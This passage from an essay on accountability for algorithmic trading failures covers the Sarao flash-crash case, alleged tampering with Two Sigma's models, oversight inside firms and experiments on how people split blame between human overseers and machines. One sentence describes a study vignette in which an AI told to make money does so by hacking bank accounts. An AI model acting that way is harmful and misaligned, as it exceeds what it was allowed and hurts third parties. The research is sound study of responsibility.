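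In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted placing thousands of orders he did not intend to execute and making at least $12.87 million from trading against the false prices they created. He also admitted using the layering program "extensively" on 6 May 2010, when he switched it on about 14 times. The agreed facts do not mention that day's flash crash, so his conviction does not depend on any link between his orders and the crash. The omission does not prove that prosecutors had abandoned the claim of a link, because a plea needs only enough facts to support the charges.

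Sarao's plea agreement calculated an advisory range of 78 to 97 months in prison from the size of his gain, the number of victims and how he carried out the fraud, with a reduction for accepting responsibility. In January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had spent in a London jail after his arrest. The government had asked her not to give him more time in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that she cited his cooperation in other cases and his agreement to forfeit almost $13 million. MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016) reported that the CFTC's settlement imposed $38 million in sanctions and a permanent trading ban.

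Sarao was therefore criminally punished for spoofing, although his public reputation came from the crash. Both of those headlines tied him to it, and the MLex summary went further, saying he made the plea "in connection with his role" in the event. Reports also tended to overstate his illegal profit. Fortune (2016) described the alleged spoofing as "reaping a roughly $40 million profit", but in the complaint that figure was his total profit from trading E-minis between 2010 and 2014. He admitted to making a third of that illegally, although the plea agreement treats this amount as a minimum.

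### Whether his orders caused the crash

The complaint uses Chicago time and the official report uses New York time, which makes the order of events easy to miss. In New York time, the sequence was:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:17 | Sarao places his stack of sell orders |
| 2:32 | The fund company's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:40 | Sarao cancels the stack |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The E-mini falls by more than 5 per cent |
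| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:51 | The fund company's algorithm finishes |

On 6 May, the steepest fall in prices began about a minute after Sarao had removed his largest orders. This is awkward for the prosecution, whose expert had concluded that prices typically rebounded when Sarao stopped.

The order imbalance also suggests that Sarao played a limited role in the crash. When he cancelled the stack, it was nearly as large as all the waiting buy orders combined. If his orders were at most 29 per cent of the sell side, everyone else's sell orders must have outnumbered the buy orders by at least two to one. He also used the same technique on well over half of the nearly 400 trading days that investigators examined, without a comparable crash. But he used it with unusual intensity on 6 May, changing his orders so often that his modifications covered more contracts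 than those of the rest of the market together.

The best argument that Sarao helped cause the crash is that fake orders can do harm before the trader cancels them. Two hours of apparent selling pressure may have persuaded other traders to sell or to stop buying, and cancelling the orders would not have brought those buyers back at once. His smaller orders also continued until 2:45. Establishing how much this mattered would require showing how other traders' algorithms would have behaved without him, which is much harder than showing that he was active and that the market was unbalanced.

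Sarao's lawyers went too far in denying that he contributed to the crash. HuffPost UK's *Trader Accused Over Wall Street 'Flash Crash' Can Be Extradited, Judge Rules* reports that they called the alleged link "nonsense" and said he had stopped trading an hour before the market plunged. The times in the complaint contradict their account of when he stopped.

Independent opinion has mostly been sceptical of the prosecution. In a working paper of January 2016, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin disputed that Sarao could have been a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. Euromoney's *‘Hound of Hounslow’ loses extradition appeal* described what appears to be the same paper. According to the article, the researchers thought that algorithmic traders had withdrawn from the market, leaving it vulnerable to large sell orders,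 and challenged the claim that Sarao had made a material contribution. They took no position on whether his trading was legal.

District Judge Purdy, who approved the extradition in March 2016, wrote that the crash "cannot on any view be laid wholly or mostly at Navinder Sarao's door", as Fortune reported. Purdy was deciding whether to send Sarao to the United States and did not try the facts, so the remark is not a verdict on causation. It still carries weight because he rejected all of Sarao's arguments against extradition. It also does not contradict the American authorities, who had alleged only that Sarao contributed to the crash. The evidence makes it plausible that he contributed a little, but not that he played a leading role.

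"Scapegoat" is a closer description of Sarao's role in the crash than "moral crumple zone", though he had committed a serious crime, spoofing, on the same day. Like a person in a moral crumple zone, he had limited control over the market's collapse and took a good deal of blame for it. But he was deceiving people in the market, not overseeing it on anyone's behalf. Blaming him also did little to shield the system, because the official report had described the market's weaknesses in 2010, and regulators had started adding automatic trading pauses for individual shares within weeks of the crash.

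### Yadav on the limits of fault

The law professor Yadav (2016) opens *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* with Sarao's case and agrees with those who doubt that "a bit-player" could have caused the crash alone. She argues more broadly that rules built on one party's liability no longer suit automated markets, whichever standard the law uses.

Securities law mostly relies on three standards of liability. Some offences, such as fraud, require intent or at least recklessness. Others require negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Some technical breaches carry strict liability, so an authority need only show that the breach occurred. Yadav thinks each standard fails differently when algorithms do the trading. An intent rule excuses traders who take dangerous risks without meaning harm. A negligence rule lets traders impose large losses on others as long as they took reasonable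 precautions. Strict liability would cover both cases, but it would also punish so many unavoidable errors that enforcement could become arbitrary.

She considers such errors unavoidable because programmers have to write instructions in advance for markets they cannot predict. The errors can spread between exchanges in seconds, especially when many firms' algorithms react alike. The resulting losses may be far larger than the responsible trader could pay, and a penalty that exceeds someone's wealth adds little deterrence.

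In the flash crash, the fund company apparently meant no harm, so a rule requiring intent would not have made it liable. A negligence case would have had to show that selling at 9 per cent of volume was unreasonable, though CME considered the order a legitimate hedge. Sarao did intend to deceive, but the gains he admitted were tiny compared with the nearly $1 trillion of share value that briefly vanished, and no finding of individual fault could have covered that damage.

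His conviction also shows a limit to Yadav's criticism. Intent was easy to establish once investigators had the emails in which he ordered a program designed to avoid trades. Rules based on fault work reasonably well against someone who builds an algorithm to cheat, but they are inadequate when authorities use the cheating to explain an event that also depended on a badly chosen sell algorithm, high-frequency traders and the withdrawal of buyers.

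Yadav would shift some of the burden to the exchanges, which see trading first and can discipline traders or halt the market. They also earn fees from the firms they supervise, which gives them a reason to be lenient. She proposes that exchanges help pay for losses from algorithmic mishaps when the trader responsible cannot, and that regulators consider slowing trading by fractions of a second. CME's dealings with Sarao support the first proposal. It responded to 1,613 error messages by alerting his broker, and might have done more if it had been liable for part of the losses. The five-second pause gives some support to slowing trading, because it helped end the E-mini's fall before anyone had worked out who was at fault. However, an exchange that shared the losses might interrupt honest trading too readily, and the fund company would still have placed its order in a slower market.

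### Two Sigma's unlocked models

At Two Sigma, the possible wrongdoer worked inside the firm. The hedge fund, which manages more than $60 billion, trades on forecasts from computer models. Researchers design the models, and the firm approves them before use. How a model behaves depends on its parameters, numerical settings that determine, for instance, how strongly it responds to a piece of data. Approval offers little protection if someone can change the parameters afterwards.

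In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced a settled order against two companies in the Two Sigma group. The SEC found that employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the models in or before March 2019. According to Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, employees also warned senior management that staff could make unauthorised changes, but the firm delayed effective safeguards until the problem had affected investment results. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) put the delay at four years.

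According to the order, one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes between 2021 and 2023, which materially affected 14 live models built by him or by people who reported to him. As a result, some clients lost about $165 million, and others gained more than $400 million that the firm had not intended. Clients gained overall, but those gains did not compensate the clients who lost money, and the models were no longer following the strategies the firm had approved.

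Two Sigma voluntarily repaid the $165 million during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties also covered a separate breach of the whistleblower protection rule, so only part of the $90 million was for the weak controls.

Prosecutors charged Wu eight months later, on 11 September 2025, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Each charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Prosecutors alleged that Wu secretly changed the parameters of models after the firm had approved and released them, and tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that he did this to increase his pay, which reached about $23 million for one year.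 Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reported that the SEC filed a parallel civil suit the same day, alleging that the conduct took place between November 2021 and August 2023.

As of that announcement, Wu was a fugitive. Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025) reported that he was believed to have returned to China. The SEC's findings about the firm come from a settlement, and the accusations against Wu come from an indictment and a lawsuit that he had not answered in court. Neither the findings nor the accusations were decided at trial, though the firm accepted a penalty based on the findings.

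If the allegations are true, Wu had nearly complete control, because he knew what the approved models were supposed to do, could change them, and had almost two years to stop. The colleagues who approved the models had little control, because the settings they had approved were no longer in use. If Two Sigma had blamed one of them for the losses, that person would have been a much better example of a moral crumple zone than Wu.

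### Guilt and the known weakness

Prosecutors described the firm as the victim of an employee it had trusted "to act with integrity", and their announcement did not mention that the firm had known of the weakness. The SEC said the firm had failed its clients by leaving that weakness unfixed. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an employee can cheat a firm that is also neglecting a duty to its clients.

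The firm's share of the blame is hard to dismiss, because employees had identified the problem more than two and a half years before the alleged tampering began. Prosecutors also allege that Wu made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm had uncovered his scheme. If so, he could still alter the models when the firm already had a specific reason to stop him. Two Sigma's founders were falling out when the episode came to light (ThinkAdvisor, *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors*, 2025), but it is unclear whether this contributed to the firm's delay in acting.

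Requiring a second person to approve each parameter change would have blocked the alleged changes after release, or at least forced Wu to deceive someone else, but it would not have exposed misleading test data submitted before approval. The firm's negligence therefore does not fully explain the alleged fraud, which would have required Wu to exploit the weakness deliberately, dozens of times.

Sarao's guilt does not settle what caused the flash crash. He deserved punishment for spoofing on that day and many others, but prosecutors and newspapers linked his name to a collapse in which the evidence suggests he played a minor part at most. Convicting Wu could make Two Sigma's failure look like one man's dishonesty. The SEC reduced that risk by acting against the firm first. Even if a court convicts Wu on every count, senior managers had been warned before he allegedly changed anything.

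## What people inside trading firms say about who answers for an algorithm

In the earlier cases, most of the evidence about discipline inside firms came from the press, such as the reports that Citigroup put a trader on leave and Goldman Sachs suspended four technology specialists. Researchers could in principle learn more by interviewing people at trading firms, and they have done many such interviews. GARP, an association of risk managers, reports that one book by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie draws on more than 300.

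No interview study appears to have asked systematically whom firms punish when an algorithm goes wrong. Some studies cover other subjects. *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* deals with traders' emotions and self-discipline, and Lange's *Organizational ignorance* examines ignorance and imitation within trading firms. The studies closest to the question look at how firms control risk, so they help show who could have prevented a failure, but not who was punished for it. Direct evidence about blame comes mainly from research at one energy trading firm and from a few employees of another firm, Jane Street, describing their employer.

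### Two theories of accidents

Min and Borch's *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (2022) is the broadest of the risk studies. Between 2017 and 2020, they and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, mostly firms that specialise in algorithmic trading, but also brokers, exchanges and regulators. They looked most closely at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies. They interviewed 18 people there, some several times, made three visits and read internal incident reports.

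Min and Borch drew on two theories of why complicated systems fail. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, which Perrow called complex interactions. The systems are also tightly coupled, so each part feeds directly into the next and leaves people little time to step in. Perrow worked from the Three Mile Island accident, which Elish also uses. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can increase the danger by making a system more complicated or its operators overconfident.

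High-reliability theory starts from organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Its proponents credit these organisations' safety record to good management. Staff report failures while they are still small, distrust simple explanations, and closely watch daily operations. They prepare to recover from surprises, and in an emergency they defer to whoever has the most expertise, regardless of rank.

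Min and Borch were mainly interested in preventing failures, but the theories also have different implications for blame. If an accident was bound to happen, the people who built the system or allowed it to run are most responsible. If better organisation would have prevented it, the managers are most responsible. Neither theory makes the person operating the system the obvious culprit.

Min and Borch argue that both theories apply to automated markets. Their main example of reliable practice is an incident in February 2017, when a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables connecting Tyler Capital to its exchange in Chicago. The firm's trading system was in the exchange's data centre and kept trading, but staff in London lost their fast connection for monitoring its orders. After an automatic alert about the lost connection, the head of trading took charge under a procedure written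 in advance. He or she tried the exchange's slower monitoring tool, decided it was not good enough and used the kill switch.

Unlike Citigroup's monitoring staff, he had an alert that clearly concerned him, a procedure to follow and undisputed authority to stop trading. He also used the switch when the system was not losing money, whereas firms usually wait for heavy losses. Even so, the process took almost 30 minutes, and Knight Capital collapsed in 45. Min and Borch expect most firms to react much faster to a failure in the trading system itself, but they conclude that human procedures need automatic backups.

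After the incident, Tyler Capital's staff reviewed its cause, its effect on the business and how well they had responded, which are all questions about risk control. In 2018 the firm came closer to addressing who answers for an algorithm when it hired an American law firm to stage a market disaster and then question Tyler Capital as a regulator would. Staff had to loosen some of the controls to make the disaster possible. The lawyers judged the protections extremely strong, but Tyler Capital still tightened some of its monitoring procedures. The exercise tested whether the firm could account for its system, not whether one employee could.

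Tyler Capital is not typical. The researchers thought it had gone further than most firms, and it let them publish its name, perhaps because it hoped to set a standard for the industry. Its example shows what an overseer can do with proper support, but it isn't evidence of how common that support is.

Min and Borch also found that it is hard to judge people who stop an algorithm. An overseer who does so during a crash may be doing the job well and still making the crash worse. During the flash crash of May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data ran late, and many firms' systems stopped trading because their two sources of prices did not match. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers from a falling market. According to the official report, these pauses did not play a dominant part in the crash, but later researchers disagreed.

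### Signing off what others wrote

European rules on algorithmic trading, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, require a senior manager to authorise each algorithm and compliance staff to understand in general terms what it does. Both traders and independent risk staff must monitor it in real time. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* reports 2021 interviews with 19 practitioners about these rules. Thirteen were senior staff at investment firms and three were regulators. They were recruited through a professional network, so they are not a representative sample, but their anonymity may have made them franker.

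Several interviewees doubted that compliance staff could challenge the people who build the algorithms. One senior compliance officer thought that "very few people outside of the front office and developers" could explain even in basic terms what each algorithm did. Another said that most compliance staff had no background in the field and had to accept what the programmer told them, so they did not provide an independent check. An interviewee who had spent much of their career in algorithmic trading compliance said, "I can't read code." A manager outside compliance said that traders "would pull the wool over the eyes of compliance people".

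A compliance officer in this position could easily end up in a moral crumple zone. The officer's approval is on file, but it relies on the knowledge of the developer whose work the officer was supposed to check. Sterz and colleagues would say that such an overseer lacks adequate knowledge of the situation. The danger is greater if, as one interviewee suggested, British audits focus on whether someone properly signed off each step.

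So far this is only a risk, because none of the interviewees could recall an incident caused by a failure of the checks before an algorithm went live, so they had no experience of who took the blame for one. Ignorance is also not always an excuse, since a compliance officer can refuse to approve an algorithm that nobody will explain, and a firm can hire people who understand it. One interviewee wanted to recruit monitors from former traders and programmers and make them sit exams. Another said his firm had called in consultants a month before the rules took effect and asked for the minimum. The managers who made that choice had plenty of control over what their staff would later understand.

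Some decisions are also made far from the person who has to sign off on them. One interviewee worked for the British arm of an American group that chose its technology and suppliers centrally, under different regulations. A manager in the British arm could be answerable in London for a system that colleagues in another country had chosen.

An experienced surveillance specialist said his team looked for suspicious patterns after the event, and that he would tell the trading desk to do any real-time monitoring. That may be reasonable for detecting market abuse, but it leaves the desk to catch its own mistakes if nobody independent is also watching. Several interviewees said their firms had a kill switch, and one said his had none because it did not trade with its own money. The interviews did not cover who was allowed to use the switches, although this is essential for deciding who could have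 stopped a bad order.

Competent monitors may also be in short supply, according to the article *Keeping the robots honest*. In it, Jason Conn, Citi's head of operational risk for electronic trading, says there is "no script" for managing the risks of algorithms and that other banks do it differently. If a bank has no settled method, its overseer can be blamed for missing a step that another bank would never have assigned to that job.

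A law Germany passed in 2013 required firms to label orders with the algorithm that produced them, so that regulators could trace a trading decision. According to Min and Borch, a researcher named Coombs found that the rule gave compliance officers more power and brought them closer to daily trading. But according to *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, Coombs's interviews also revealed small firms that openly broke the law because they did not understand algorithms they had bought from others.

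ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* points out that some machine-learning systems are so complex that even their developers can't explain why they made a particular trade. It adds that teams within a firm often compete with each other, and that managers have trouble keeping track of what the teams build. Teaching compliance staff to read code would help with conventional algorithms, but much less with these complex systems.

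### An anonymous error log

The best evidence about attitudes to blame comes from an energy trading firm where Meghan Leaver worked during her doctorate. For *Human factors in financial trading*, Leaver and Reader (2016) set up an online log where staff could report errors and near misses. They made it voluntary and anonymous because of what they called a generally accepted negative culture in the industry towards admitting error, a claim they took from earlier research and did not test.

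Over two years, staff filed about 750 usable reports, or roughly 1 per cent of the firm's trades. The researchers found slips and memory lapses in 61 per cent of them, including many typing errors. Yet 90 per cent of the incidents involved more than one team. This supports Elish's view that control over a failure is usually spread among several people, even when one person's slip began it. The log covered trading in general, not only algorithms, so it is better evidence of how trading floors handle mistakes than of who answers for an algorithm.

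In her doctoral thesis, *Human Factors in Financial Trading*, Leaver (2017) examined roughly 1,000 further incidents and concluded that the skills of the firm's traders had averted 96 per cent of the errors. She called traders the "last line of defence". The 96 per cent figure is probably too high, because people are more willing to report a mistake they caught than one that cost money. Only 70 per cent of the first batch of reports were near misses.

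The earlier paper credited "system controls" for those near misses, but the example it gave was a back-office team that cross-checked trades. The AIhub essay described this kind of misplaced credit.

Leaver also analysed ten British trading scandals and found weaknesses in the firm's safety culture in every one. She argued that this contradicts the usual story of a few unethical rule breakers. Her conclusion is relevant to blame, but the scandals involved misconduct, and she relied on regulators' notices. A regulator justifying a fine will emphasise what the firm did wrong, so she was likely to find weaknesses.

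### Reviews without blame

Liora Friedberg, an engineer at the large trading firm Jane Street, says "there's really not a blaming culture here." She was speaking on *Solving Puzzles in Production* (2024), an episode of the firm's own podcast, Signals and Threads. After a serious incident, she says, staff write a post-mortem, a report that sets out the sequence of events, the cause and what the firm should change.

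Friedberg's host and colleague Ron Minsky is more cautious. The firm tries to have the person whose action caused the trouble write the report, and he admits this is awkward, especially when the author must also describe other people's mistakes. Friedberg says newcomers learn to write these reports by watching colleagues admit errors and keep everyone's respect. If a newcomer caused a major incident, she thinks their mentor should probably have prevented it. In this example, the firm still assigns responsibility, but to the more experienced person.

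Friedberg's team also studies how staff respond to alerts. Some alerts appear and vanish before anyone acts, and staff who see too many stop paying attention. Minsky worries about people clicking alerts away to clear the screen, as if trying to win a video game. Records of how staff responded to alerts could have shown how routinely Citigroup's desk dismissed its warning box.

Doss, another Jane Street engineer, describes in *Production Engineering When Trading Billions of Dollars a Day* an incident, combined from several real ones, in which the firm traded on the previous day's prices. Two weeks earlier, an exchange had emailed notice of a change to its data, and someone at the firm wrongly decided that it did not matter. A software bug then kept the system from recognising the prices as out of date. An automatic control halted the orders within two minutes of the market opening, too late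 to prevent the damage. Doss says that in the post-mortem the firm would mostly have asked whether it could have caught the problem before the opening.

When someone in the audience asked about the missed email, Doss replied that almost none of these notices require any action and that staff had made the same mistake several times. He was equally forgiving of Knight Capital's engineers. He called their disastrous repair a reasonable thing to try and admitted that he, like Knight, had reused a software flag. Yet he recommended the SEC's order against Knight as "an amazing postmortem", a use of the order that Allspaw had objected to on Kitchen Soap. Doss evidently found it easy to draw sympathetic lessons from a document written to justify a penalty, perhaps because he does the same kind of work as the people in it.

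Both accounts come from current employees speaking on platforms that the firm also uses to attract recruits. Anyone the firm had dismissed over an error would be unlikely to appear there. Neither Friedberg nor Doss mentions bonuses, promotions or dismissals, and a kindly worded review could still be followed by a smaller year-end bonus.

A talk published by IT Revolution touches on the difference between blame and punishment. Researchers studied one incident each at IBM, the online marketplace Etsy and the stock exchange IEX, and one theme they identified was "blameless versus sanctionless". A firm can decline to punish someone whom everyone still considers at fault, or it can write a report that faults nobody and then let the person go. An outsider who read that report would not learn that the person had lost their job.

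## Experiments on how people divide blame between a human overseer and a machine

Psychologists can use invented cases to study whether people would have judged Citigroup's trader differently if a human dealer, not an algorithm, had sold the shares. Interviews cannot show this. In a vignette experiment, participants read a short account of an accident and rate how much each party is to blame, often from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign participants to versions that differ in a single detail, so any difference in average ratings comes from that detail or from chance.

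These experiments support part of Elish's claim that operators take more than their share of the blame. People often still blame an overseer who was badly placed to prevent the accident. But they also blame machines and the people who designed or commissioned them, sometimes more than the overseer.

### What a fair test has to hold fixed

Suppose an order to sell shares goes out ten times too large and the overseer does not stop it. One group reads that an algorithm sent the order, and another that a human dealer did. If the first group blames the overseer more, this could be a moral crumple zone, or readers may assume that an overseer has more authority over a program than over a colleague, and assign blame accordingly. A fair test would therefore tell both groups what the screen showed and that the overseer had ten minutes to cancel the order with one click.

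Elish claims that overseers get more blame than their control justifies, so a second comparison should keep the algorithm the same and vary the overseer's control. One group reads that the overseer had ten minutes and a working cancel button, and another reads that the whole order went out in one second. If average blame falls from 70 points in the first group to 20 in the second, people are taking control into account, but if it falls only to 65, they are blaming the overseer for something nobody could have stopped.

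The results also depend on how the experiment measures blame. Participants who rate each party separately can blame everyone, but those who must divide 100 points can blame one party less only by blaming another more, so dividing points causes some shifting of blame by itself.

### Two drivers and one pedestrian

The best-known early experiments are about cars. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, ran five studies in which a car kills a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a primary driver and a backup whose job was to correct the primary driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Sometimes only the backup made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian for no reason. In other versions both did, the primary driver by heading for the pedestrian and the backup by failing to step in.

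The first study had 786 American participants. When only one driver made a mistake, they blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants rated the human about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale that combined blame with causal responsibility.

That gap shrank in later studies. It was 11 points among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles about the crash, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 who also read such articles. The 2.6-point gap is statistically significant but very small. It comes from the best sample, so the American public as a whole probably favours the machine much less than the first study suggested.

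*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, the 2018 preprint by Awad, Levine and colleagues, gives average ratings that show where the gap came from. People blamed the machine less when it worked with a human. As primary driver, it scored 57 with a human backup and 68 with a second machine as backup. People blamed a human backup about equally for failing to correct a machine (73) and for failing to correct another human (74). The ratings are better evidence for Elish's claim that the operator's presence protects the technology than for her claim that the operator takes undeserved blame.

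In other cases from the same experiments, people mainly blamed the machine or its maker. When a machine backup swerved into a pedestrian, the machine received a blame score of 84, and the human driver, who was not at fault, received 19. When a fully automated car failed to avoid someone, the car or its manufacturer received 76 and the person inside received 33, although that person had no part in the driving.

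Knight Capital's failure resembles the experimental cases with one mistake, since its router sent orders that no trader had asked for. At Citigroup there were two mistakes, because the trader confirmed a huge order and the bank's controls let much of it through. If the findings carry over to trading, the public would probably blame the software less in a failure like Citigroup's. But Awad and Levine did not vary whether the human could realistically have reacted in time, so their results cannot show that the human received more blame than they deserved.

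### Whether a machine partner makes things worse for the human

A newer paper, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), did find that people hold a human more responsible when the human's partner is a machine. In four studies, about 1,800 participants in total read about a two-member lending team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they had to imagine themselves as the human, although people usually try to avoid blame.

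Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as having little autonomy, since it works within limits set by others. Ratings of autonomy helped explain the effect statistically, but ratings of whether the AI had a mind did not. This explanation makes the result weaker evidence for a moral crumple zone. The scenarios left the cause of the mistake unclear, and participants apparently assumed that the human had more freedom to question or overrule the decision, which might be true in a real bank. The experiments show whom people suspect when they know little, roughly as the public does on the first day of a trading failure.

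*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. This agrees with Awad and Levine's results for cases in which only one driver made a mistake. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

Other experiments suggest that people may shift blame toward the machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI's ability to foresee this at 68 and the user's at 38. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports experiments by Joo in which people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. In Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, Joo expresses concern that this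 reduces blame on the people involved and could make AI a moral scapegoat.

The overseer's share of the blame therefore depends heavily on how people think of the machine. Few people would see a humanlike mind in a program that splits an order into equal slices, so its overseer can expect it to take little of the blame. An AI agent that chooses its own trades might take more, and this might help the firm that deployed it as much as the overseer.

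*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports that people may judge someone who delegates a task more leniently after a bad outcome if the task went to an artificial agent instead of a human. But in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants gave a human adviser about 38 points of responsibility for a selfish decision and an AI adviser about 36, so people who followed AI advice were relieved of slightly less responsibility. A manager who hands trading to an algorithm resembles the delegator, and a trader who accepts its suggestion resembles the person taking advice. The two results hint that automation may protect the manager more than the trader, but a two-point difference is too small to support much.

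### Overseers who could not have helped

The experiments most relevant to Elish's idea vary the overseer's ability to step in. In one, 250 people read about a partly automated car that crashed after suddenly signalling its driver to take over. In some versions, the driver's mind had wandered during the long stretch of automated driving. Participants recognised that this driver was less able to react, but they did not blame the driver less or shift blame to the car or its manufacturer.

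This may be weaker support for Elish than it looks, because participants may have considered the wandering mind a fault in itself. Many of them argued that someone who uses such a car has agreed to supervise it. Research on attention suggests that people can't reasonably be expected to do this for long periods, but the participants may not have known that. A cleaner test would make the driver unable to prevent the crash through no fault of their own, for example by having the warning come only half a second beforehand.

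A manual control can increase the blame a human receives, even if the control goes unused. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) reports that people blame the human more when a machine has a manual mode, yet they prefer such machines even when the AI is more efficient and the extra mode costs more. In one of the paper's experiments, described in the American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control*, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. When the car had an override, participants saw the human as more of a cause and thought more about what the human could have done differently.

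Blaming an overseer who had an override is sensible if the override would have worked, but unfair if nobody could have used it in time. Sterz and colleagues call an override of the second kind a pseudo-option. A trading firm that gives its monitoring staff a kill switch, but no clear way to recognise a bad order, may be making them easier to blame without giving them much control.

People also seem to pay little attention to what kind of oversight a person exercises. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two experiments with 780 participants in total. Participants considered a case in which a hospital's AI system gave a patient too low a priority and the patient died. They rated the nurse who operated the system, the IT staff who designed it, the board that commissioned it and the AI itself. The nurse's rating was about the same whether the nurse had to approve every decision or only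 intervene when necessary. The rating differed greatly only when the system ran without human oversight, presumably because people then blamed the nurse much less.

Approving an order is a different job from watching for a bad one. Citigroup's trader had to click before the order could go ahead, while the monitoring desk had to notice alerts among its other work. If lay people treat the two jobs alike, they will tend to overestimate how much control the monitors had.

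The second hospital experiment also varied the system's design. In the bad version, the AI did not respond properly to the considerations people would think morally decisive, and its behaviour could not be traced to anyone who understood its abilities and limits. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the design was bad, but their ratings of the nurse did not change. This counts against Elish's claim that blaming the operator shields the designers, because participants blamed both. But it supports her concern for the operator, because learning of the bad design did not lead participants to reduce the nurse's responsibility.

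People do give some weight to ability when they assign blame. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), a study of AI mistakes in a mushroom-picking game, found that blame depended on whether participants thought each party had a duty to prevent the harm and was capable of doing so. But outsiders can misjudge what an overseer was capable of, especially when they know the overseer had a stop button but not how much time there was to press it.

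Faas and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software offered them six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, though participants may not have known this. Those who had a choice felt more responsible for the crash than those with only one action, but having six choices made people feel no more responsible than having two. The results suggest that an overseer may accept blame too readily after a failure. They do not show whom others would have blamed, because participants judged only themselves.

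### The cost of overruling a warning

In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues studied how jurors judge a human who dismisses a problem that a machine caught. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other. Some participants read nothing about AI, and the rest read one of four versions that included it.

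AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for the brain bleed:

| What the AI did | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The case did not mention AI | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

Overruling a correct AI warning therefore raised the share who sided against the radiologist by almost 17 percentage points. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was about six points lower than without AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

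Some of the penalty is fair, because a radiologist who has seen a warning has more information than one who has not. But the jurors, unlike the radiologist, knew that this warning was correct. Dismissing a warning is routine if 199 of every 200 are false alarms, but reckless if half of them are real. The team also found that jurors were less inclined to find the radiologist liable when they learned the AI's error rates, according to Penn State.

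The same reasoning applies to the 711 warnings at Citigroup, which seem damning to anyone who does not know how often the desk's earlier warnings had been harmless. Employers own the records of past warnings, so a trader in a dispute with the firm may struggle to get the best evidence in their defence.

The order in which the human and the machine do their work also affects whether jurors hold the human liable. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. Jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable for missing it if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, rather than only afterwards. The harm to the patient was the same in both cases, so the jurors were apparently giving credit for a more careful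 procedure. AJMC (2026), a healthcare news site, notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce a radiologist's liability when the AI misses the problem.

Earlier research on treatment decisions fits this pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation and then harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) summarise the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice. An overseer who knows this has a reason to agree with the machine even when it seems wrong, which would defeat the purpose of having an overseer.

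### What happens to the machine's share

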